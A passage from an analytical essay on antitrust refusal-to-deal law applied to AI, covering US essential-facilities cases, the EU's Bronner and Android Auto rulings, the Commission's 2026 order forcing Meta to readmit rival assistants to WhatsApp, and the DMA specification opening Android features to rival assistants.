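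The U.S. Supreme Court then restricted that route in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to lease parts of its network to competitors. In late 1999 many of those competitors' orders went unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the government and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of the competitors, then sued Verizon for monopolisation. All nine justices agreed that the claim should fail, three of them only because the firm was an indirect victim.

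The majority gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing:

- It may weaken the incentive to invest, both for the monopolist and for rivals who could build something of their own.
- It requires courts to set prices, quantities and other terms, which they do badly.
- It makes competitors negotiate with each other, which may help them to collude.

These reasons apply to AI unevenly. If a company had to share each new data centre, both it and its rivals would have less reason to build them. But letting a second assistant read a phone's screen takes some engineering and uses up almost nothing the phone maker needs. A judge could also order a phone maker to give rivals' assistants the same permissions as its own, whereas an order to share compute would have to cover price, delivery dates and the type of chip. Collusion is a real risk in an industry with so few suppliers, although the FTC's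 study found that cloud companies and developers already exchange a lot of sensitive information.

The U.S. Supreme Court said it had "never recognized" the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or reject it in this case. The doctrine would have served no purpose because regulators could already order Verizon to share. No American regulator has a similar general power over AI chips or assistants, so an AI company couldn't use that part of the decision as a defence. But the Court also endorsed Areeda's view that judges shouldn't order access if they would have to supervise it from day to day. A court may therefore refuse to order access where no regulator could supervise it.

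The Court also distinguished Verizon's network parts from the services in the earlier cases. Otter Tail already carried power for some customers, and the Aspen company sold lift tickets to the public. Verizon offered its network parts only after the law forced it to. An AI company could make the same argument about an internal model or a phone feature that only its own assistant uses.

In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers that rented AT&T's lines complained of a price squeeze, in which a supplier charges rivals so much, and its own customers so little, that the rivals can't make a profit. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals also has no duty to set prices that leave them a profit. Suppose a developer charges a rival $25 a month for a typical subscriber's API use and sells its own assistant for $20. Under *linkLine*, the rival can't win merely by showing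 that these prices leave it no margin. It would have to prove that the developer had a duty to supply it, or that the $20 price was itself illegally low.

Lower courts have since read *Aspen Skiing* very narrowly. Erik Hovenkamp, a law professor, reports that most federal appeals courts now require claimants to show a history of voluntary dealing, a short-term loss of profit for the defendant, and no conceivable reason for that loss except to gain monopoly profits later. As of 2023, no claimant had won a final judgment on such a claim since *Trinko*. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticizes the Court for giving lower courts a minimal role in enforcement and for disparaging ideas it had accepted a decade earlier, such as the theory that a monopolist can use its power in one market to gain an advantage in another.

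### Applying the elements to AI

The table applies the *MCI* elements to four things that an AI company might refuse to share with a competitor.

| Asset | Does a monopolist control it? | Is it impossible to duplicate reasonably? | Has the owner denied access? | Is sharing feasible? | Element most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier compute | Unlikely, since the largest owner has about a quarter | Often, within the time a developer has | Hard to prove if the owner only delays delivery | Not if all the chips are in use | Control by a monopolist, then feasibility |
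| A frontier model's API | Unlikely while several developers compete | No, rivals soon offer similar models | Clear if the owner closes the account | Yes, the owner already sells it | No reasonable duplication |
| A phone's assistant features | Depends on whether each type of phone counts as its own market | Yes, only the operating system's owner can grant them | Clear if only the built-in assistant has them | Probably, subject to privacy and security | Control by a monopolist |
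| A messaging service | Possible in some countries, harder to show in the US | The user network is, but an assistant can use its own app | Clear if the owner bars rival assistants | Probably, since assistants can use ordinary messages | No reasonable duplication |

Even if a developer defined a market narrow enough to show that a cloud company had a monopoly over compute, the company might still be able to refuse access because it had no spare capacity. The Seventh Circuit accepted that an owner may turn a competitor away from a building that has no space left, and it stressed that MCI hadn't asked AT&T to abandon any of its facilities. A cloud company with no idle chips could make the same argument. This defense would be strongest during a shortage, when compute is also hardest to replace.

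Many people can use a telephone network or a road at once. Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller, who support the essential-facilities doctrine, would apply it more readily to this kind of infrastructure, as Thomas Nachbar explains in the Competition Policy International collection. But an accelerator running one developer's model at full capacity can't run another's at the same time, so a court that ordered a cloud company to share scarce chips would have to decide whose work should stop.

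The claim over a model's API fails for a different reason. If other developers catch up as quickly as Goldstein and Salib argue, a company that loses access to one API can usually find a replacement, though it may have to redo a lot of work. The claim would be stronger if one developer stayed a year or more ahead in a capability that customers insisted on, such as finding security flaws.

Phone features are the most promising target. In the same collection, Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor, makes a similar case against app stores. He argues that most people use either an Apple or a Google phone, so a developer can't replace the users of one with the users of the other. Nobody else can duplicate an app store tied to the operating system, and unreasonable terms can amount to a refusal of access. Guggenberger would let the store's owner defend itself on grounds such as privacy, security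 or harmful content. An assistant that needs to read the screen depends on Apple or Google even more than an ordinary app does.

Courts have been less receptive to the argument. Apple removed Epic Games's *Fortnite* for offering its own payment system, and Epic lost its essential-facilities claim against Apple. xAI's complaint against Apple looked more like *Otter Tail*, because xAI alleged that Apple offered ChatGPT a service it refused to Grok. The companies settled, so no court will rule on the complaint.

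The main difficulty in arguing that a messaging service is an essential facility is that an assistant can reach people in other ways, as ChatGPT does. A claimant would also have to prove a monopoly. The FTC failed to do so in its case against Meta, though that case concerned social networking and not messaging alone.

### Access that the owner later withdraws

*Aspen Skiing* seems to fit AI companies that open their products to outside developers and later cut some of them off. Suppose a model developer has sold API access to the maker of a coding app for two years. It then launches its own coding app and closes the app maker's account, even though it has spare capacity, the app maker offers to pay the full list price, and hundreds of other customers keep their access. Like the Aspen company, the model developer has ended a voluntary arrangement and refused to sell a product that it still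 sells to others.

The claim could still fail if the court requires proof that the model developer sacrificed short-term profit. Suppose the coding app brought the developer $4 million a year in profit. If enough of the app's users move to the developer's own app to bring in $5 million, the developer is $1 million better off in the first year. Such a court would probably rule for the developer, even if the other company closes. In the Competition Policy International collection, Hovenkamp criticises the requirement because a company can often exclude a rival without losing money at any stage.

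A claim can also fail because it is brought too late. Slawson describes how the FTC accused Facebook of cutting off the connections between potential competitors' apps and its network. In 2021 the court held that Facebook could lawfully refuse access to companies it had never dealt with. Facebook had previously given access to some of the others, but it had cut them off years before the FTC sued, too long ago to justify the order the FTC wanted. An AI start-up that loses its API access would have to act quickly, while it is struggling to keep its product running.

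A supplier can avoid an obvious break by starting out generous and then slowly worsening its service, as the supplier in Besanson's model does. It never ends the relationship, so there is no clear event to compare with the cancelled ski ticket. In *Trinko* the Court worried about asking judges to sort innocent delays from deliberate ones, and slow responses from an AI model would raise the same problem.

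The law also gives companies a reason to shut rivals out from the start, even though users might be better off with temporary access to rival products than with none. A phone maker that lets rival assistants read the screen for three years and then stops may face a lawsuit, but one that never allows it is almost certainly safe.

### The dispute over revival

In 2020 the Democratic majority on a US House committee recommended reviving the doctrine to deal with large technology companies. Guggenberger agrees and argues that the usual objections rest on exceptional cases. The theory of a single monopoly profit, for example, assumes that buyers have no alternative, but Amazon's customers can buy the same goods in an ordinary shop. He adds that managers may want a bigger company even if it isn't more profitable, because size brings them status.

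Guggenberger argues that critics who worry about judges making mistakes count the cases where courts wrongly order access but overlook those where they wrongly allow exclusion. He adds that courts and agencies could hire more experts. He accepts that access doesn't create competition for the facility itself, and often favours breaking up companies, either instead of requiring access or in addition to it. This concession is important for compute because a right to rent Google's chips would leave Google in control of them.

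Taladay thinks those who want to revive the doctrine would turn an exception into a general right to other people's property. Guggenberger has proposed access where the market offers "insufficient alternatives", which Taladay considers much easier to prove than that a facility is essential. Taladay suggests that if a shopping site stocked 52 brands of heavy-duty stapler, the maker of the 53rd could sue. The example is unfair to Guggenberger, who also requires that sellers be unable to duplicate the facility. But it points to a real difficulty, because a phone has a limited number of prominent places and dozens of assistants might claim one.

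Nachbar objects that Section 2 of the Sherman Act requires both monopoly power and anticompetitive conduct, but none of the *MCI* elements directly tests whether a refusal was anticompetitive. A phone maker, for example, might keep an assistant off its system because the assistant leaks data or because it threatens the phone maker's own product. Nachbar argues that if a court adds a requirement to tell these reasons apart, it is applying ordinary monopolisation law and no longer needs a separate doctrine. He would have courts treat a facility's importance as evidence of market power, and order access as a remedy after a company has broken the law in some other way.

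The search case against Google roughly followed this pattern, since Judge Mehta ordered data-sharing only after finding the contracts illegal. This approach avoids punishing a company just for owning something valuable, but it doesn't help a rival whose supplier refuses access without breaking any other rule. Nachbar also warns that access orders work best when the need for access and its technical form are fairly stable. Regulators spent years defining how other companies could connect to AT&T's telephone network, and the ways assistants work with phones change much faster.

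Hovenkamp takes a middle position. He would keep the strict rules for a company that wants a monopolist's core technology to make a competing version. He would relax them for a company that has built its own product and needs the monopolist's platform only to reach customers. In the second case, courts would treat the refusal like tying and look at its effect on competition rather than past dealings or lost profits.

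He illustrates this with a hypothetical version of the *Microsoft* case in which people could install Windows programs only through Microsoft's app store, and Microsoft kept Netscape's browser out. The harm would have been much the same as in the real case. But if Microsoft had excluded rival browsers from the day the store opened, it would have won under the current rules on refusals to deal, because it would never have dealt with those rivals.

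This approach suits an independent assistant, which has its own model and needs only permissions from the phone. It suits compute less well, because a developer that wants a cloud company's chips to train a competing model is asking for help in making the product, and the cloud company probably isn't a monopolist. Hovenkamp expects courts to change course only if a claimant directly asks them to reconsider the existing rules. He also suggests limiting these claims to products that the monopolist already offers to companies it doesn't compete with, so that judges can copy those terms instead of inventing prices. A phone maker could escape that limited duty by withholding its most valuable assistant features from every outside company.

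## Refusal of access in European law and the WhatsApp order

The US Supreme Court has sometimes held a company liable for refusing to deal with a rival, but it has never endorsed a general essential-facilities doctrine. The Court of Justice of the European Union has a general test for when a dominant company must share its property with a competitor, though for many years it was very hard to meet. In 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed the rules for digital platforms in a case about an app for charging electric cars. In June 2026 the European Commission relied on that judgment to make Meta readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp.

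### Newspapers on the doorstep

The strict rule comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian daily with less than 4% of national circulation. Mediaprint, a much larger publisher, ran the only nationwide system for delivering newspapers to people's homes early in the morning, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it. The Court of Justice held that a refusal like Mediaprint's is abusive only under three conditions:

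1. Access is indispensable to the rival's business, meaning that no actual or potential substitute exists.
2. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the rival.
3. The owner has no objective justification for refusing.

The first condition was the problem for Bronner, because people could get his newspaper by post or from shops and kiosks, even if they would have preferred home delivery. He argued that his newspaper was too small to support its own delivery system, but the Court held that he needed to show that a second system would be unprofitable even for newspapers with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

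An AI start-up would usually fail this test. It can't build a messaging service as big as WhatsApp, but a judge would ask whether a competitor on Meta's scale could, and whether the start-up could reach people through its own app or website instead.

The Court was strict because a duty to share interferes with the owner's property rights and its freedom to choose whom to deal with. Companies may also invest less if they expect to have to share.

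### Exceptions to *Bronner*

Over the next 25 years the Court kept the test but applied it to fewer disputes. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) traces several exceptions in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*. A dominant company can't rely on *Bronner* if it gives rivals access but on unfair terms, as the Court held in *TeliaSonera*, *Slovak Telekom* and *Google Shopping*. *TeliaSonera* concerned a price squeeze, and European law on price squeezes is almost the reverse of the American *linkLine* decision. The test also doesn't protect publicly funded infrastructure that the company doesn't own. That exception comes from *Lithuanian Railways*, in which a railway company had torn up a stretch of track.

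Before 2025, a company that stopped supplying an existing customer could still rely on the refusal-to-supply rules. Its earlier supply counted against it, but not always decisively. In *Watch Repair*, watchmakers had stopped selling spare parts to independent repairers, and the Commission held that the earlier sales did not by themselves make the refusal abusive.

### The charging app

Android Auto puts some of a phone's apps on a car's screen. The Italian electricity company Enel wanted drivers to be able to use its app for finding and booking charging points there. Google had no template for charging apps, meaning a standard design that would let them work on the car's screen, and it refused to provide one. The Italian competition authority saw Enel as a potential rival because Google Maps, which didn't show charging points at the time, could add them later. It found that Google had abused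 its dominance.

Enel would probably have lost under *Bronner*. Clifford Chance's *EU's highest court in Android Auto* (2025) points out that Enel's app remained successful without Android Auto, which would only have made the app more attractive to drivers. But in February 2025, answering questions from an Italian court, the Court of Justice held that access doesn't have to be indispensable when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use. Google had invested in Android Auto knowing it would carry other companies' apps, so admitting one more wouldn't fundamentally change the business it had planned.

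| Question | *Bronner* | *Android Auto* |
|---|---|---|
| What did the owner build? | A facility for its own business | A platform for others to use as well |
| How much must the rival need access? | It has no actual or potential substitute | Access need only make its product more attractive |
| What effect must the refusal have? | It would probably eliminate all competition from the rival | It could exclude, obstruct or delay a competing product, or one that might compete |
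| What can justify a refusal? | Any objective justification | Security, the platform's integrity or technical impossibility |

The owner may have to do some work for the rival. Google couldn't refuse just because no template existed or because one would be difficult to make, but it could charge a fee for developing one. Technical difficulty and a lack of resources could justify a delay. The rival's continued success doesn't defeat its claim, although a court may treat that success as some evidence that the refusal did no harm.

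It isn't always obvious which test applies. Mediaprint delivered one newspaper that it didn't publish, and the Court still judged its refusal under the strict test. In *Android Auto*, by contrast, the Court treated the access Google had already given others as evidence of the platform's purpose.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to rivals

The WhatsApp for Business API connects a company's own systems to WhatsApp, so that an airline, for example, can reply to passengers in the app. According to Schrepel, Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI developers then used it to offer their assistants as contacts that people could message. Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies.

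On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the API. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. Ordinary businesses could still use AI to serve their own customers. The ban left Meta AI, which Meta had already built into WhatsApp, as the only general-purpose assistant available there.

Meta said that the chatbots sent too many messages and needed a different kind of support. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* reports another explanation, that Meta had no way to make money from them. Meta charged businesses for marketing messages and similar templates, which an assistant that only answers questions doesn't need. Both explanations could be true, and neither rules out that Meta wanted to protect Meta AI.

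In July 2025, the Italian competition authority had already opened a case about whether Meta was illegally tying Meta AI to WhatsApp by building it into the app. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, on 25 November the authority added the new terms to that case and began a procedure for interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect competition during an investigation. The authority used the language of *Android Auto*, describing the API as infrastructure that Meta had developed partly for others. It also worried that only Meta could use conversations with WhatsApp's enormous audience to improve its assistant.

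In December, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and in January Brazil's authority intervened, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Zapia, whose assistant left WhatsApp on 15 January, credits Italy and Brazil with forcing Meta to reopen the service.

### From objections to an order

The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. The complainants included the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor, according to GDN Online. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which set out its provisional case, and warned that it might impose interim measures.

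Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp on 4 March but charged €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. A developer whose assistant sent a user ten replies a day would owe Meta about €15 to €40 a month for that user. Few developers could recover this, since most people use assistants without paying. In supplementary objections on 15 April, the Commission took the provisional view that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement.

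On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the WhatsApp terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free replies. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, or impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. After the deadline, the law firm Steptoe noted that there was still no public confirmation that Meta had complied.

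The Commission has rarely used this power. To do so, it must show an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* counts only one earlier interim order since the power took its present form in 2004, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. (The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) misdates that order to 2009.)

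The Commission acted less than eight months after Meta announced the ban, whereas its case over Google's Android contracts took eleven years. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said that slow enforcement had let dominant companies entrench themselves in earlier technology markets. In Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, she argued that the market for assistants might also have tipped before a normal investigation ended.

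### How the Commission answered Meta

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored their meaningful access.

The Commission wrote that "access does not need to be indispensable", because Meta had developed the API for other companies and had opened it to them. It asked instead whether Meta was departing from normal competition and whether Meta's conduct could exclude rivals. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found that no other decision cited *Android Auto*.

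How much an assistant needs WhatsApp depends largely on its size. The technology writer Gruber (2025) tried ChatGPT there and found it slower than the ordinary app and running an older model. Readers suggested one good use for it, on flights where Wi-Fi is free only for messaging. But the developer of TheLibrarian.io, a small work assistant, wrote in *Built to Last on WhatsApp and Beyond* that 85% of the assistant's 25,000 users mainly used it on WhatsApp. The developer didn't expect the ban to apply to such a specialised product, but a general-purpose assistant with a similar audience could have lost most of its users at once.

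Meta's technical argument was a weak defence of a complete ban. Assistants had used the API since 2023, and if the number of messages had become a problem, Meta could have limited each provider's traffic. The answers also used little of Meta's computing capacity, because rivals generated them on their own servers and WhatsApp only delivered them.

The Commission treated the March tariff as equivalent to a refusal but didn't decide what Meta could lawfully charge. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a price of zero. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, observed that when Ribera announced the order, she said competitors couldn't sustain the fee but gave no figures to support this.

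In its decision, the Commission also addressed the usual objection that a duty to share discourages investment. It reasoned that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access", so Meta could no longer say that access would weaken its incentives. This reasoning covers the money Meta has already spent, but it is less convincing for companies that haven't yet built their platforms, because they can see what happened to Meta and plan accordingly.

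### Meta's appeal

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the case as a test of the Commission's rarely used power. Meta must obey the order during the appeal unless the court suspends it. Google waited four years for the General Court's ruling on its Android contracts. If Meta waits as long, the order will have expired before the court rules.

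Steptoe describes a precedent that should worry the Commission. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, which sold data on pharmaceutical sales. The court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

### Free access for the largest AI companies

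Meta's main public objection is that the Commission has let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

This is partly right. OpenAI can easily reach Europeans without WhatsApp, yet the order gives it the same free access as a start-up. Carrying OpenAI's messages costs Meta money, and Meta's other business customers may end up paying part of that cost. However, Meta itself made these replies free in November 2024, and the Commission only restored that price. Half of the companies that complained were American, which also makes it harder to see the order as protection for European companies.

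A better long-term rule might be a modest fee based on cost, perhaps with a free allowance for small developers, so that Meta would not have to carry ChatGPT's traffic at a loss. But the Commission would first have to find out what a message costs Meta to deliver, and Meta could dispute every figure while its rivals remained shut out of WhatsApp. Free access for everyone is crude, but officials can quickly check whether Meta is providing it. That is a good reason to use it in a temporary order, though a weaker reason to keep it for three years.

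### Whether indispensability still matters

Lawyers disagree about what the Commission will have to prove in its final decision. Steptoe expects the case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive, although it accepts that an abuse is easier to establish when a company withdraws access it once gave. The Commission says it doesn't have to show indispensability. Months before the ban, Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* argued that *Android Auto* would probably prevent Meta from excluding rivals.

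The Commission will probably lose if Steptoe is right, because ChatGPT became the leading assistant before it was on WhatsApp, and even a small developer can offer an app or a website. On the Commission's own view, it still has to show that the ban could hold back competitors, but that is much easier.

The Commission seems to have the better reading of *Android Auto*. Meta plainly built the API for outside businesses to use, and had accepted assistants on it for more than two years. Schrepel points out, however, that the decision gives this earlier access a new role. It helped the Commission avoid the refusal-to-supply test, whereas in older cases a history of supply was one fact to weigh under that test.

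Meta could reply that it built the API for businesses to talk to their customers, not for AI companies to distribute a competing product. This argument has some force because the Court's reasoning depends on the owner's purpose when it invested. But Google hadn't planned for charging apps either, since it had no template for them, and the Court still didn't require access to be indispensable.

### Whether the rule reaches compute

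A cloud, like WhatsApp's business API, is built for outside customers, so under *Android Auto* a rival AI developer that was refused chips by a dominant cloud company would seemingly not have to prove that no other supplier existed. Nobody has tested this in court, and the developer would first have to prove that the company was dominant. Even Amazon's share of the cloud business is too small for a European court to presume dominance.

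The greater difficulty, as under the American doctrine, is that chips already in use can't serve anyone else. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accelerators, rents out 60,000 and uses the other 40,000 for its own assistant. A rival asks for 20,000. To supply them, the company would have to halve its assistant's capacity or turn away existing customers. Google lost no comparable resource by letting Enel's app onto car screens.

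*Android Auto* would probably give the cloud company a good defence, because a lack of resources can justify a delay. A company with no free chips could promise to serve the rival when its next data centre opens. But an AI developer that waited nine months could lose most of what it stood to gain. A judge would have to decide whether the shortage was real or whether the company had created it by moving chips to its own assistant.

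The purpose test is also awkward to apply to capacity that moves between uses. Google divides its chips between cloud customers and its own models. A court could apply *Android Auto* to the first group and *Bronner* to the second, even if the chips were identical and in the same building. Google could then avoid *Android Auto*, the easier test for a company seeking access, by assigning more of its new chips to itself. Meta had no cloud business in early 2026, so its data centres would almost certainly come under *Bronner*.

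A pending dispute over a Bulgarian gas pipeline may clarify the law on limited capacity, since pipeline capacity is also limited. The pipeline was built with public money, and another company had the legal duty to give access to it. In April 2026, Advocate General Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, said that *Bronner* could still apply. If the Court agrees, it will be harder to argue that public funding alone brings a data centre under a more generous test.

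The older cases on unfair terms may be more useful than *Android Auto* to a developer that needs chips. If a dominant cloud company accepted a rival's order but filled it after similar orders from other customers, the rival could complain about the terms of access without proving indispensability. A court could require the company to treat outside orders alike without taking chips from anyone already using them. Equal treatment wouldn't help the rival if the company stopped renting out new chips and kept them all for its own assistant.

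### Platforms that never open

The *Android Auto* ruling may give companies an incentive to stay closed. Wolters Kluwer's article on the Italian cases raises the possibility that a dominant company could have more freedom if it built infrastructure for itself and clearly limited access from the start. If Meta had allowed only customer-service messages in 2022, it would have had a stronger case for excluding assistants, though the API would still have been open to other businesses.

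If a company allowed only its own assistant and apps on a new device, such as a pair of smart glasses, a rival that wanted access would have to meet the *Bronner* test. The same test would apply to a powerful model that a developer uses internally and has never sold through an API. Even a one-year trial for outside developers would be risky for the company, because a regulator could later treat it as proof that the company had built the product to share.

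However, the same article points out that platforms depend on attracting different groups of users, and that few people want a phone without other companies' apps. A young platform can therefore rarely succeed if it keeps all other companies out. Staying closed suits an established company with a large audience that can make most of the products its users want.

Phone makers can refuse rivals access less freely in Europe than in the United States. If a phone maker had never let rival assistants read the screen, a rival could argue that the whole operating system exists to run other companies' apps and that screen reading is one more connection the phone maker must provide, like the missing template in *Android Auto*. The phone maker could still defend its refusal with a specific security reason. It is uncertain whether a court would consider the whole operating system or only the screen-reading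 feature. The Commission could avoid that question when it ordered Google to open parts of Android in July 2026, because it acted under the Digital Markets Act, whose duties don't depend on whether a company has shared a feature before.

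## Access duties set in advance

Once the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, such as an operating system, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies a fixed list of duties to that service. Unlike in an ordinary competition case, the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm.

Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, sets out the usual thresholds. The company needs an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service needs 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Many of the duties turn the outcome of an earlier dispute into a general rule:

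| Earlier dispute | Standing duty of a gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| Google showed its own shopping service above rivals in search results | Rank its own and other companies' services on fair terms |
| Google tied Search and Chrome to its app store | Let users change defaults easily and offer them a choice |
| Rival programs lacked technical information they needed to work with Windows | Give other companies free use of the operating-system features its own services use |
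| Google's contracts kept rival search engines too small to improve | Share anonymised search data with them |

A rival that relies on these duties doesn't have to show that access is indispensable, and the gatekeeper usually can't defend itself by arguing that its conduct helps users overall.

The weakness of such a list is that legislators have to write it in advance. The EU adopted the DMA in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, so its general duties need interpreting for AI. The Commission can do this through specification proceedings, which end in a binding decision on how a gatekeeper must comply. These take about six months, whereas the case over Google's Android contracts took eleven years. Even so, rivals may not get the Android features that matter for AI until August 2027, nearly four years after the Commission designated Android in September 2023.

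### What Google must open on Android

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what Google must do for rival AI services under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features in four groups. The groups cover what an assistant has to do: open easily (invocation), detect what the user is doing (context), carry out tasks (actions) and have enough of the phone's processing capacity to work well (resources).

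| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of the current app and see what is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to a spoken name, even when the display is off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to apps' data | Search data from several apps in one place | Yes |
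| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Show a flight number during a call without a request | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate a supermarket's app in the background | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
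| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use Google's small Gemini Nano model | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own model on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Of the 13 features in the Commission's April draft, 11 survive, although Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12. It treats access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as a separate feature, but the Commission now includes that access in structured integration. Wolters Kluwer also counts proactive suggestions as dropped, whereas the Commission describes them as part of context-aware intelligence.

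Google must open all of them in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The one exception is allowing several companies' hotwords to be active at once, which is due in Android 19, by 1 August 2028. The April draft had set most deadlines at the start of 2027.

Access must be free and work as well as it does for Google's own services, including on phones from other manufacturers. Google can't require a rival to be the default assistant before getting access, or put the feature behind extra settings. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must offer that function to others at the same time as it does to its own services. This should prevent Google from giving rivals the current version of a feature while reserving a better one for Gemini.

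Wolters Kluwer argues that a gap at any one stage would make fair competition unrealistic. An assistant that responds to its name but can't open the taxi app is little more than a chatbot. However, the order covers only access to the phone. Gemini Nano can summarise a text or proofread an email on the phone, but harder requests still go to a data centre. A rival could have access to all 11 features and still depend on Google or another cloud company for chips.

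### Google as certifier of its rivals

Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its operating system. For five of the 11 features, the Commission allows Google to limit access to assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. These five include most of what makes an agent useful, such as operating other apps and searching the data stored in them.

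Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. The standards must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants.

Wolters Kluwer thinks this returns to Google much of the control the Commission meant to take away. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some of the standards are vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users, but the Commission did not say how strong that evidence must be.

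The Commission was much stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it specified how iPhones must work with other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. It held that a gatekeeper can't choose who benefits from Article 6(7) or exclude companies merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify its trust. It also distinguished integrity, which the law protects, from security and privacy in general. Yet Google may now assess whether a rival keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities and has good procedures for testing its assistant, which comes close to letting Google decide whether it trusts the developer.

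Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than headphones. That would be reasonable, because a faulty agent could send money or delete someone's email. It is harder to explain why the Commission drew the line so that an assistant needs a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to receive live input from the microphone and camera. The user has to consent to both.

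The critique is strongest on appeals. Because access is free, Google loses no fees by rejecting a rival, and it may gain the rival's users. A developer that Google rejects in late May 2027 would have about two months before the features reach users to persuade an appeals body that Google appointed. If the Commission appointed that body instead, Google could still raise security concerns.

The final decision also makes Google's compliance harder for outsiders to monitor. The draft would have required Google to submit public versions of its monthly and half-yearly progress reports, but the final decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. The Commission also replaced several requirements to provide a particular API with requirements to achieve a result. A developer can test whether a documented API works, but proving that an assistant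 responds as well as Gemini takes many measurements. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission has enough staff for this.

### Security and the case for the order

Google's main objection is that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without the existing safeguards. Google says in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already have safe access to Android and that phone makers help to vet them. The Commission found that many key features are available almost exclusively to Gemini and that assistants users install themselves can't use them. Both statements may be true if a phone maker can grant special permissions to an assistant it builds in. But then a rival needs a deal with each phone maker to get those features, because having users install its assistant isn't enough.

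Apple, which faces the same duty for iPhones, also opposed the April draft, arguing in its response that the Commission was wrong to extend access to uses that the gatekeeper doesn't pursue with its own services. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy*, such objections serve as a shield for the companies' control over their platforms. Hirst (2026) reports in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says* that competition commissioner Ribera told reporters consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about their privacy.

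The International Center for Law & Economics' *Europe's Privacy Paradox* compares the Android order with the search-data order issued the same day. It argues that companies must pass independent audits to get anonymised search records, while an assistant needs little more than consent to read identified people's messages in real time. The comparison overlooks certification, which covers the data stored in apps and control of other apps. But the criticism is fair for the order's treatment of ambient data, where a consent prompt is the main safeguard and many people will tap "allow" without reading it.

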